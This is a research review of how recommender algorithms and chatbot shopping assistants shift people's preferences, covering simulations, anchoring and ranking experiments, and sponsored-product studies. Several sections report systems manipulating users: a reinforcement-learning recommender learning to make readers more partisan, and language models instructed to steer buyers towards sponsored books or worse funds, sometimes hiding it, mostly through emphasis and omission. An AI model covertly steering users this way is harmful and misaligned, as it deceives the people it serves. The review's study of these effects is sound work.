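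It is harder to say which choice satisfied her preferences better, even if her click probabilities measure exactly how much she likes each genre. By her initial tastes, ten videos of A are worth 6.0 and ten of B only 4.0, so B was the wrong choice. After ten rounds of B, she would value ten more videos of B at 9.0 and ten of A still at 6.0, so by her new tastes B was the right choice. The 7.5 clicks that the service recorded combine six different sets of tastes, because her probability of clicking on B rose from 0.4 to 0.9 along the way. Asking her at the end doesn't settle the question either, since she would approve of B after ten rounds of B and of A after ten rounds of A. The answer depends on which of her preferences somebody decides to count.

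The numbers are also the same whatever B is. The change looks like an education if B is opera and like harm if B is conspiracy videos. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about its own examples, where a different story can reverse people's judgement of an influence while the mathematics stays the same.

### Systems that plan ahead

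Recommenders have traditionally aimed at the user's immediate response, but YouTube, Meta and others have also worked on reinforcement learning. In this method, software tries different actions and learns which ones bring the highest total score over time. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) studies what such software might learn to do to people's political views.

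Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a recommender that shows a user 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each of the five users starts with a probability of clicking on each type of source. The moderate left-winger, for example, initially clicks on left-wing articles with probability 0.3, centrist ones with 0.25 and right-wing ones with 0.1. Kasirzadeh and Evans assume that an article from the opposing side makes a user more partisan, which raises her chance of clicking on articles from her own side.

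The software learned a strategy with three phases. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session finding out what they liked. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on. By the second half, these users were more left-wing than before, and it showed them left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't try to change the centrist's tastes, because it could gain nothing in the simulation by doing so.

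Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits user tampering if it would have learned to make different recommendations in a world where recommendations had no effect on tastes. This test is clear, but it doesn't separate good influence from bad. In the ten-round example, always showing B would count as tampering even if B were something worthwhile, such as opera.

The result depends on the assumption that opposing views make people more partisan. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this assumption on research on social media users but say that they greatly simplified it. If right-wing articles made left-wing users more moderate, the strategy would lose its reward. The strategy also earned little more than a crude rule that recommended at random for ten rounds and then kept to the source with the best record. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training kept leading to the manipulative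 strategy although a safer one was nearly as good. But the small difference also means that the company in the simulation could have avoided the problem with little loss of reward if it had known to look for it.

### Why short-sighted systems are not a complete answer

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that rewarding software only for the next click can fail as a remedy, even if nobody changes the software's stated goal. Auto-induced distributional shift occurs when a system's own behaviour changes the data it later receives, as when a news feed changes its readers.

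Krueger and colleagues first tested programs that either cooperate or defect in each round. Cooperating lowers a program's score by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. A program that counts only the present round should always defect, and programs trained in the ordinary way did so. The researchers then trained many copies at once and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Copies that happened to cooperate tended to score higher and so multiplied, and large populations often ended up cooperating. By the same logic, a company that compares several recommenders over a month and keeps the one with the most engagement may select the one that changes its users in ways that most increase engagement, even if each recommender counts only immediate results.

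Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. They assumed that showing people an article always increases their interest in its topic, and that people visit more often if they like what they see. Selecting the best-performing programs made the recommendations accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. Within a few hundred rounds, one type of reader typically dominated the audience. The simulation's rules guaranteed some drift, but selection increased it. Krueger and colleagues tried moving each program between separate groups of readers so that it could not benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

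Short-sighted software can also change people without such selection. Suppose the service in the ten-round example shows B three times only to test whether the user likes it. Her probability of clicking on B is now 0.7, so software that maximizes only the chance of the next click will show her B from then on.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short-sighted and long-term systems on simulated users. These users gradually adopted tastes they expected the service to satisfy, and some tastes made their choices easier to predict than others did. The long-term system drove most users towards one narrow set of tastes, and the short-sighted system pushed them less strongly in the same direction.

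To measure the damage, the researchers scored the chosen items against three sets of tastes: those users had at the time, those they started with, and those they would have developed from random recommendations. They also trained a long-term system to do well on all three scores together.

| Average total score | Short-sighted | Long-term | Long-term, trained on all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| By tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
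| By initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By tastes under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The long-term system scored highest of the three on engagement, the usual measure, shown in the first row. But judged by the preferences its users started with, the choices it led them to make had slightly negative value. The third system produced almost a third less engagement than the long-term system but did far better on the other two measures.

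Carroll and his co-authors propose that companies make such comparisons before they release a system, using a model trained on past records to predict how tastes would change. In their simulation, the predictions ranked the systems correctly but overrated the harmful one. One long-term system had a predicted combined score of 7.17, but its true score was 3.36. The method also requires the company to know how tastes turn into choices, which it would have to guess for real people. Carroll and his co-authors say they designed the simulation so that a long-term system would act on its incentive to change users, an incentive it would not have in every real service. Their standard for natural change is also open to question, because random recommendations influence users too.

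### Feedback loops and homogenisation

Tastes can become extreme even when a system neither plans nor competes with others. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) represent a user's interest in an item by a number. The higher the number, the more likely she is to click on the item. In the simplest case, a click raises the number and ignoring the item lowers it. They prove that if the service keeps showing her the item, her interest will eventually grow or shrink without limit.

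Jiang and colleagues then simulated five recommenders that each showed a user five items at a time. Under four of them, the user's strongest interests quickly narrowed to the five items whose appeal grew fastest with exposure. More accurate systems narrowed her interests faster, with perfect knowledge of the user the fastest and random recommendations the slowest. They suggest adding new items at a steady rate or faster, so that no item has to appear indefinitely.

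The proof that interest never comes back assumes that a strong interest keeps growing, on average, with each further exposure. Someone who is sick of a song after hearing it thirty times does not fit this assumption. Jiang and colleagues accept that the outcome depends entirely on how the user responds, and say that a recommender can only speed up or slow down a process that the user's own psychology makes possible.

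Their model has one user, so it can show a person's interests narrowing but not different people becoming more alike. Allison Chaney, Brandon Stewart and Barbara Engelhardt simulated a whole population in a 2018 paper whose title states the result, *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. The confounding arises because records of what people chose also reflect what earlier recommendations offered them, so software trained on those records can't separate people's tastes from the effects of its own past recommendations. However, people who see the same ten items will make similar choices even if their preferences differ, so more uniform choices don't prove that preferences have become more uniform.

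### Which tastes should count

Carroll, Foote and others (2024) examine whether a better objective could solve the problem. In their model, how a person scores the system's actions depends on the person's state of mind. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He doesn't want the first one and scores it at −100 points, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at +100. If the system adds up his scores as he gives them, the total is positive from the third round.

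Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for a simple class of models in which a person has two possible states of mind and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the changed person would give a higher average score than the original person ever could, a system that plans far enough ahead will always make that change. But planning less far ahead can also be harmful, so no planning length is safe in every case. Clickbait, for example, gets the next click but damages trust later, and avoiding it was one reason YouTube explored longer planning.

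They then compare eight objectives that differ in how they count a person's tastes. The table shows how each applies to the ten-round example, assuming that without the service the user would have watched genre A and kept her original tastes.

| What the system tries to satisfy | Genre chosen | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Her tastes at each moment | B | Rewards changing her |
| Her final tastes | B | Ignores every earlier objection |
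| Her initial tastes | A | Can hold her to tastes she would have outgrown |
| The tastes she would have had without the system | A | Gives up on helping her tastes improve |
| Her tastes at each moment, without altering their course | A | Often allows the system to do almost nothing |
| Her next response only | A | Can still favour clickbait |
| Tastes that the designers consider correct | Depends on the designers | Someone must decide what is correct |
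| Every version of her, none of which may end up worse off than without the system | A | Often allows only inaction |

A's frequent appearance in the middle column doesn't make it the right answer, because the rules that choose A would also have kept her away from opera. A system that relies on initial tastes can also still influence people. Carroll and his co-authors borrow an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. A system that served this initial ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, unhappy. They conclude that each of the eight objectives either permits harmful influence or is too cautious to be useful. They are still hopeful that systems can make acceptable compromises, since people manage to help friends with changing wishes without first settling the theory.

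Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid choosing between tastes. They call something delicate if it is hard to say what it should be and easy to harm on purpose, and they suggest political beliefs as a possible example. They propose giving a system credit only for effects on its score that don't come about through changes in the delicate thing. In the ten-round example, the service would score every showing of B as if the user's probability were still 0.4. Ten showings would earn 4.0, so it would choose A. The service would gain nothing by changing her tastes, but if her friends got her interested in B and her probability rose to 0.7, it would show her B.

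Taking away a system's incentive to change people makes them safe only if its unintended effects on them are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in the news simulation that Krueger's team had built, where that condition fails because mere exposure changes readers. Their method slowed the drift in readers' interests with no meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, and accurate ones caused more because they kept returning to the same topics.

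### When more engagement means less benefit

A service can also fail people whose tastes never change. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model a platform that wants its users to be happy but infers what they want from what they do. They compare it to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied the bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest may have been hoping that the host would take the bowl away.

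Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. The reflective self values the posts up to some point, after which it would rather do something else. But whenever a post appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The reflective self foresees this and decides whether to open the app at all.

Suppose, for illustration, that a user wants to see ten posts on average, and that each of these is worth 1.5 to her. Every post takes time that would have been worth 1 to her elsewhere, so she gains 0.5 from each post she wants and loses 1 on each post after that. If half of all posts trigger the impulse to continue, she will see one unwanted post on average. That average rises to four if 80 per cent of posts trigger the impulse, and to nine if 90 per cent do.

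| Feed | Wanted posts | Unwanted posts | Length of session | Net benefit to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
| More posts that trigger the impulse | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| More posts that she values | 13 | 1 | 14 | 5.5 |
| Still more posts that trigger the impulse | 10 | 9 | 19, if she opened it | −4 |

The second and third feeds produce equally long sessions, but the second has removed most of the benefit she gets and the third has increased it. A company that measures only session length can't tell them apart. If it keeps moving in the direction of the second feed, engagement will rise until she sees that a visit is no longer worth it and deletes the app. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that this explains why some of the heaviest users suddenly quit. They don't conclude that engagement is always a bad guide, since refilling a bowl of salad is harmless. The platform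 therefore has to find out which kind of content it is offering.

The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the real ones. As with second-order desires, a person's considered view may deserve less authority than the model gives it, and some people are too strict with themselves. The model also does not show how many users have the problem, which researchers have tried to measure with surveys and paid choices.

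### Errors in measuring preferences

*Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) removes the inner conflict as well, leaving only imperfect measurement. In its model, a well-meaning system chooses between mainstream and niche content for each person, using an unreliable signal of what that person likes.

Suppose 100 people out of 1,000 prefer the niche content, and the signal is right 80 per cent of the time for everyone. It will correctly flag 80 of the 100 niche fans, but it will also wrongly flag 180 of the other 900 people. Most of the 260 people flagged therefore prefer the mainstream, so the system's best guess is to show them mainstream content too. Nobody sees the niche content, even though the signal is usually right and the system is designed to please everyone.

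Haupt shows that when the errors follow a bell curve of the same width for both groups, niche content loses more of its share as the errors grow. His broader theorem, that niche content can never get more than its fair share if the errors are symmetrical between the groups, is too strong. If the signal in the example were right 95 per cent of the time, it would pick out 95 niche fans and 45 others. Most of those 140 people would prefer niche content, so the system would show it to 14 per cent of users when only 10 per cent wanted it. Haupt also proves that with lopsided errors the share can be anything from zero to twice the size of the minority. Measurement error can therefore make a population's choices more uniform without changing anyone's tastes, but it doesn't always do so.

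### Users who resist

Most of these models treat people as passive. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, ask what happens if a user notices the influence and deliberately ignores some recommendations. In their model, her opinion after each click is a weighted average of her initial opinion, the current opinions of people around her and the position of the item she clicked on. If she doesn't click, the item has no direct effect. Whenever her opinion has moved further from its starting point than she will accept, she becomes less likely to click in future.

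In a simple case, a user has no friends, her opinion starts at 0 and every recommendation stands at 1. When she clicks, her next opinion is an average of her original opinion, her latest opinion and the recommendation, with weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. If she always clicks, her opinion settles at 0.5. If she then stops clicking, it falls by two-thirds each round, to 0.17 and then 0.06.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that when everyone else stays passive, the cautious strategy limits drift better than clicking at a fixed rate. They also find conditions under which a user who cares enough about keeping her opinion is better off using it, despite the content she misses. But under their rule her willingness to click never recovers, and it falls to zero if the recommendations and her friends' opinions are far enough from her own. Her friends can still pass on to her what they have absorbed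 from their own feeds.

The strategy also requires a user to remember what she used to think and notice how far she has moved, which is difficult if the change was gradual. The model assumes that her original opinion keeps pulling her back. This is doubtful for political views, since a field experiment on X found persistent effects. The model also treats any lasting change of mind as a loss, even one that came from a good argument.

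### Fitting a model to real people

Researchers have begun to base these models on measured behaviour instead of assumptions. For *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2026), D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues first showed 432 Americans lists of ten articles about a news event, in random order. Participants clicked on one article from each list and said whether they would like or share it on social media. Each place higher in the list made a click 1.09 times as likely, so the top article was about twice as likely to be clicked as the bottom one. People preferred articles from their own side. Those with extreme views said they would like or share about half of what they read, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for everyone else.

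D'Ignazi's team put these measurements into a simulation and then tested its predictions on 1,534 people, whose clicks changed the order of the articles for those who came after them. One version of the ranking counted only clicks and was the same for everyone. The other gave left-wing, centrist and right-wing participants separate rankings and rewarded articles that people liked or shared. Under the second version, participants on the left and right clicked on extreme articles from their own side about 20 per cent more often, mostly in place of centrist articles. The simulation predicted well which topics and rankings would produce the most extreme reading, with a correlation of 0.88.

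The experiment is much closer to real behaviour than a simulation with invented users, but it tested an extreme design. A click followed by a like or share counted 101 times as much as a click alone, whereas Facebook counted a reshare as at most 30 likes. The experiment also changed the separate rankings and the reward for likes and shares together, so their effects can be distinguished only in the simulations. There, separate rankings did more than the reward to drive the two sides apart.

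D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people clicked on, not whether their attitudes changed, and their model keeps everyone's tastes fixed. Each participant saw only one list on each topic, so the feedback loop had no time to change anyone's preferences. The most committed participants moved extreme articles up the list, and later participants clicked on them. A platform's records of these clicks would look much like the records of an audience whose views were becoming more extreme.

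## Laboratory experiments on rankings, ratings and choice

Experimenters can measure how people respond to recommendations, which modelers have to assume. Experimenters usually change one thing, such as the rating beside a film or the order of a list, and keep the items the same.

### Ratings that influence ratings

Many services show a predicted rating before they ask people for their own. This may cause anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a number from a wheel of fortune influenced people's guesses about how many African countries belonged to the United Nations.

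In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) looked for the same effect in film recommendations by asking people to re-rate films. People who saw no prediction were largely consistent with their earlier ratings. When the system showed a prediction one point above or below the old rating, the new rating tended to move in that direction.

These people were recalling films they had already seen, so the prediction may simply have made up for a hazy memory. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, avoided this problem by collecting ratings straight after viewing. They showed 206 people the same episode of a little-known situation comedy and gave most of them an invented prediction, supposedly from a recommender, that they would rate it either 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of five. Each group had about 30 people.

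| When and how participants saw the prediction | Average rating if told 1.5 | Average rating if told 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the episode | 2.78 | 3.48 |
| After the episode | 2.88 | 3.43 |
| Before the episode, from a system described as being at an early stage | 2.83 | 3.08 |

People who saw no prediction rated the episode 3.22 on average. The gap in the first row is about 0.7 standard deviations, a medium-to-large effect by the usual conventions. But a prediction shown after the episode moved ratings about as much as one shown beforehand, and it can't have affected how much people enjoyed watching. The predictions therefore probably changed the ratings people gave rather than their enjoyment, so this is weak evidence of a preference shift. When people had reason to doubt the system, the gap was too small to distinguish from chance, so they weren't simply moving towards any number they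 saw.

The researchers then built a working recommender, which chose an unfamiliar programme for each of 197 people and predicted how they would rate it. Some people saw the real prediction, some saw one that was 1.5 stars too high or too low, and some saw none. Measured against the real predictions, ratings were about half a star higher among people who saw inflated predictions than among those who saw deflated ones. There was no detectable difference between people who saw the real prediction and those who saw none. In a third experiment, 61 people rated jokes alongside predictions that were wrong by varying amounts. Their ratings moved by about 0.35 points for each point of error, although some people weren't influenced.

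Anchoring is a problem for any service that treats ratings as independent evidence of taste. Suppose a viewer would have given a programme 3 stars but sees a prediction of 4.5. If she responds like the average participant in the joke experiment, she will give it about 3.5. The system's error will look like 1 star instead of 1.5, and the system will overestimate how much she likes such programmes. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Bockstedt, Curley and Zhang (2019) warn that the effect also makes it possible to manipulate ratings.

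People can give a high rating without spending money, so the same team also studied how much people would pay. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* describes three experiments with digital songs and a total of 169 students, according to the researchers' own account, reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2018). In the first, the researchers gave songs random star ratings and presented these as predictions based on each student's past preferences. Students were willing to pay more for songs with more stars, even after the researchers controlled for the students' actual preferences. Samples were available, so the students could have listened to the songs and judged for themselves.

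Experiments have thus found anchoring in judgements of films, television, jokes and songs. However, one team ran most of these tests, and the tests measured immediate judgements. Nobody checked whether the students still liked the highly rated songs a month later.

### The effect of position

Antenore, Panconesi and Terolli (2018), in *Songs of a Future Past*, got a different result with real purchases. They gave 1,107 people, nearly all students, €1.98 each to buy up to two of ten songs, which were American hits from 1968 that almost no participants knew. Some participants saw star ratings or download counts based on an earlier group's purchases. Others received a recommendation after buying their first song, based on what earlier buyers of that song had also bought. None of these cues detectably changed any song's share of purchases.

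In MusicLab, a 2006 experiment, download counts made popular songs more dominant, but visitors had 48 songs to choose from and paid nothing. Antenore and colleagues suggest that people rely on others' opinions when they can't easily examine the options themselves. Their own participants spent about 17 minutes on the task, enough to hear part of every song. The finding is not conclusive, though. The comparison group had to finish first to supply the download counts, so the groups took part at different times, and groups of 100 to 300 people may have been too small to reveal modest effects. Participants were also spending the researchers' money rather than their own.

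Position affected what participants bought. When all ten songs were visible in a grid, the song in the top-left place got up to 5 per cent more purchases than songs in other places, although the software had randomly chosen the song to put there. When participants had to scroll through a list that showed three songs at a time, the top two took 45 per cent of purchases. Position accounts for only part of that figure, because the researchers had put the most popular songs at the top.

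In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of a post's position from that of its popularity. They showed 585 American users of the discussion site Reddit screenshots of its feed of popular posts, and moved the same ten posts through all ten positions. Each participant saw three feeds and picked one to three posts from each to read. The odds of participants picking a post were about 40 per cent lower when it was in the lower half of the feed than when it was at the top. The researchers' summary calls this 40 per cent less engagement, but the drop in how often participants picked a post was smaller than the drop in odds. They picked the top post about 36 per cent of the time and posts in the lower half about 23 per cent, a drop of roughly a third.

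Only 27 of the 585 participants said that position had influenced them, while 550 mentioned the content of the posts. Position could still have influenced people who chose by content. Someone who reads from the top and stops after finding three interesting posts has chosen them for their content, but position determined which posts she considered. Position changed which posts people paid attention to, but the experiment detected no effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made they thought a post was. Existing tastes also mattered. An interest in the topic raised the odds of selection by about 40 per cent, and regular visits to the community where the post appeared roughly doubled them.

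Some lists encourage people to look beyond the first item. *How short expert recommendation lists change online shopping behavior* (Dolan, 2026) describes four experiments in which Victor Mejía and Samy Guesmi had 1,100 people browse mock online shops. In one, 423 people looked at perfumes on lists of different lengths, supposedly compiled by an expert or from customers' opinions. People with a short expert list spent longer reading about each perfume they opened and were less likely to pick the first one on the page. They also chose more expensive perfumes, though choosing an expensive perfume in a mock shop is easier than paying for one.

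### When earlier readers determine the order

Unlike in these experiments, the order of the items in the news experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues depended on what other participants were doing at the time. The table shows the average position of each type of article, with 1 at the top, in the shared ranking based on clicks alone and in the separate rankings that also rewarded likes and shares.

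| Ranking | Far left | Moderate left | Centre | Moderate right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks only, shared by everyone | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Separate, for left-wing participants | 4.1 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 7.6 | 8.7 |
| Separate, for centrists | 5.9 | 6.1 | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| Separate, for right-wing participants | 7.7 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 4.0 | 3.2 |

Centrist articles topped the shared ranking even though many participants held strong views. With separate rankings, the left and right no longer weakened each other's influence, and far-right articles rose from near the bottom to the top of the list that right-wing participants saw. Centrists' reading didn't change significantly.

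Participants clicked on more extreme articles for all four topics, and the increase was statistically significant for gender policy, vaccination and immigration but not for climate change. Each click depends partly on the order left by earlier participants, so these tests should be read with some caution. The researchers ran only three separate lists for each topic and version, too few to reach significance if each list counts as one observation. The pattern persisted when they grouped the clicks into blocks of 10 to 50. The experiment therefore supports the general effect better than the result for any single topic. Participants also had to click on one article about each political event, whereas at home they could have chosen something unrelated to politics, such as a cooking video.

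### Trusting software too much or too little

The influence of a recommendation also depends on how much people trust its source. In 2019 Sachin Banker and Salil Khetani reported five experiments in which consumers followed algorithmic recommendations even when these were inferior. They attributed this over-reliance to consumers' belief that algorithms have greater expertise. Their explanation fits the television experiment, in which predictions had little effect if they came from a system supposedly still at an early stage.

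Other researchers have found algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice from software that they would accept from a person. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey showed in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes were less willing to use its forecasts, even if they had also seen it do better than a human forecaster. A 2019 study by Michael Yeomans and colleagues found a similar aversion in matters of taste. Software was better than friends and family at predicting which jokes people would find funny, but people were reluctant to rely on it, partly because they thought a human's way of choosing was easier to understand.

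Experiments by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, also from 2019, help reconcile these findings. People gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm instead of a person. This preference was weaker when they chose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and among forecasting experts. Over-reliance therefore seems most likely when people know little about a subject, assume that the software knows more and haven't seen it fail. Online shoppers are often in this position, since someone who buys mediocre headphones on a recommendation may never hear the better pair.

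Six studies by Monica Wadhwa and her colleagues suggest that acceptance also varies with political outlook. Temple Now's *New study examines users’ preferences for AI-generated recommendations* (2026) reports that American conservatives were more likely than liberals to accept recommendations for films, music and recipes. The researchers think this is because conservatives place more value on consistency, and such recommendations resemble what people already like. Conservatives were less receptive to recommendations described as surprising.

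One of the six studies used a Facebook advertisement for a music app that promised recommendations based on the user's past. The click rate was 0.33 per cent in conservative counties and 0.13 per cent in liberal ones. The first rate is about two and a half times the second, but Facebook showed the advertisement only 20,902 times, so it got at most about 70 clicks. People in conservative and liberal counties also differ in many ways besides politics.

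### Whether people feel less free

People may accept a recommendation but feel that the choice was less their own. Quentin André, Ziv Carmon and colleagues argued in 2018 that systems that make choosing easier could also weaken people's sense of autonomy. Some experiments provide indirect evidence by measuring how much credit people take for an outcome or how confident they are in a decision.

Gizem Yalcin and colleagues reported in 2022 that people reacted less positively to a favourable decision about them, such as the acceptance of an application, when an algorithm made it than when a person did. Participants found it harder to see an algorithm's approval as a reflection of their own merits. Unfavourable decisions produced similar reactions whether a person or an algorithm made them. Poirier (2025) found that shoppers who use a recommendation agent, software that suggests products, tend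 to underestimate the quality of their decisions, even though the agent improves their final choices.

In terms of self-determination theory, these findings concern competence more than autonomy. A shopper may doubt that she chose well without feeling that anyone chose for her. People also have no reason to feel less free if they don't notice an influence, and few of the Reddit users thought that position had affected them.

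A more direct test would let people choose a product and then tell a random half of them that software had correctly predicted their choice. The experimenter could then ask both groups how free they had felt and let them switch products. If the people told about the prediction felt less free, being told would probably be the cause, since everyone had chosen under the same conditions. If they also switched to products they liked less, they would be giving up something they wanted in order to feel unpredictable.

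## Experiments with conversational shopping assistants

A conversational shopping assistant is a language model that discusses a purchase with the user and suggests products. Amazon's Rufus is one example, and many people use general chatbots such as ChatGPT in the same way. Previously, search engines found reviews, shops ranked their stock and advertisers promoted their products, so shoppers could decide how much weight to give each source. An assistant interprets what the shopper needs, picks a few products and makes the case for them, all in one answer.

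A determined customer can scroll down a ranked list to find the less favoured items. A chatbot may have no fixed catalogue behind it. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) explains that it can put together a small set of brands when she asks, so she can't scroll down to see what it left out. Unlike a list, the chatbot can also respond if she turns down a suggestion, by asking why and giving her another reason to buy.

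*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user who asks a chatbot about weekend trips nearby. The chatbot mentions the unreliable weather, suggests a sunnier place a short flight away and directs the user to an affiliated travel agent. A good friend might have given the same advice, so most experimenters decide in advance which product the assistant will favour in order to distinguish help from steering.

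### From two products to five thousand

Werner and his co-authors ran an early experiment in which an assistant based on GPT-4 asked people about their preferences and tried to steer them towards one of two products, without lying. Among the 39 per cent who didn't notice the steering, 76 per cent chose product A when the assistant favoured A, and 31 per cent when it favoured B. Among those who did notice, the figures were 67 and 37 per cent. The steering had a smaller effect on those who noticed it, though they may also be harder to influence for other reasons. The purchase was hypothetical, so nobody lost anything by going along with the assistant.

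*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with a more realistic choice. In them, 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books each chose one from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. Software secretly designated a random fifth of the books they saw as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page with two sponsored books at the top of every ten results. The others talked to one of five leading language models, which retrieved five books at a time, one of them sponsored.

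In one chat group, the sponsored book came first but the model described every book neutrally. In the other three, the model had instructions to persuade people to choose sponsored books. One of these three groups also saw a warning and "Sponsored" labels. In another, the model also had instructions to hide what it was doing.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
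|---|---|---|---|
| Search, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Chat with persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | About −5 points |
| Chat with persuasion and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Chat with hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | About −5 points |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time, so top placement on the search page had no detectable effect. Moving to a chat added little. Persuasion made the large difference, and the five models didn't differ significantly in how persuasive they were. But no group read persuasive descriptions on a search page, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the conversation and how much from sales copy that would also have worked in a list.

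The models praised sponsored books in superlatives and often tied them to the reader's stated tastes. Sponsored books also got 67 more words on average. The models played down the alternatives by adding warnings or describing them in a flat sentence or two. Conversations in which they did this were the most likely to end with a sponsored choice, although the researchers didn't vary these tactics at random. The models rarely made false claims in a sponsored book's favour. They steered mostly through emphasis and omission, which a customer can't detect by checking facts.

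A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero. In the group with open persuasion, only 22.3 per cent said they noticed bias, but about 80 per cent of the books those participants named were sponsored. The low scores in the two placement groups are less troubling, because there was little influence to detect.

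People who saw labels chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often than people who saw the same persuasion without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. With groups of about 400, the true reduction could plausibly be anything from zero to 12 points. The group that saw labels also took part about two weeks later than the other group. More than half of the people who saw a label still chose a sponsored book, which suggests that labels do not cancel the effect of the persuasion.

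### Whether people stood by their choices

After choosing, participants could keep the book or take a dollar instead. Between 30 and 39 per cent of each group kept it, and the groups did not differ significantly. The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in the persuasion groups, equivalent to roughly one in seven of those who had kept it.

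Salvi and his co-authors conclude that the models produced "genuine conviction". Most of those who had kept the sponsored book still wanted it after the debriefing, which is some evidence against manipulation. The steering probably did them little harm in any case. The book was picked at random from the five closest matches to what they had asked for, so on average it suited them as well as the other four would have.

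But this was a weak test. Most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue with an average price of $7.40, and in a pilot nearly everyone took two dollars instead. The groups may have kept their books at similar rates just because few people cared much about any of the books. Those who kept theirs had compared it only with a dollar, and could still have wished they had picked the one the model disparaged. Learning which books were sponsored would not have told them what the model had left out about the rest. A better test of whether people endorsed their choice would let them exchange their book for another, with equally full descriptions of both.

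People who had seen the labels changed their minds after the debriefing as often as those who hadn't. The researchers suspect that the first group noticed a book was sponsored but didn't connect this to the chatbot's arguments. If so, they knew about the sponsorship but didn't use that knowledge when deciding.

### Advice to buy something worse

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, used a choice with a right answer, unlike a choice between novels, which depends on taste. Investors first decided how much play money to pay into an index fund in each of six periods, up to 100 units. They then chose between two funds that tracked the same invented index but charged different fees. Fund A charged 2 units per payment and 9 per cent of the final value, while fund B charged 6 units and 3 per cent.

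Someone who pays in 50 units does better with fund A, which leaves 43.7 (48 × 0.91), than with fund B, which leaves 42.7 (44 × 0.97). At 100 units, B is better, leaving 91.2 compared with 89.2 for A. The index then changes both amounts by the same proportion, so the better fund for a given payment stays better whatever the market does. Economists call the other fund dominated.

Without advice, 63.7 per cent of investors chose the better of two funds. Others consulted an adviser that promoted one of the funds at random.

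| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot presented as the bank's | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant, paid by commission | 80.1% | 48.8% |

The same chatbot raised the share of good choices by 23.6 percentage points or lowered it by 29.3, depending on its instructions. The drop was not due to errors about the fees, because the model was right 99 per cent of the time when the researchers asked it which fund was better. A smaller group of professional financial advisers was more persuasive than the lay advisers but less persuasive than the chatbot.

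Investors who used the bank's chatbot knew that the bank might profit from their choice, and they followed its advice just as readily. But they didn't know which fund would earn the bank its bonus, and it is hard to correct for an adviser's bias without knowing its direction. They also had little reason to check the sums, because under the experiment's payment rules the worse fund cost them less than ten pence on average. People choosing a real pension might take more care, but they would also face more complicated fees.

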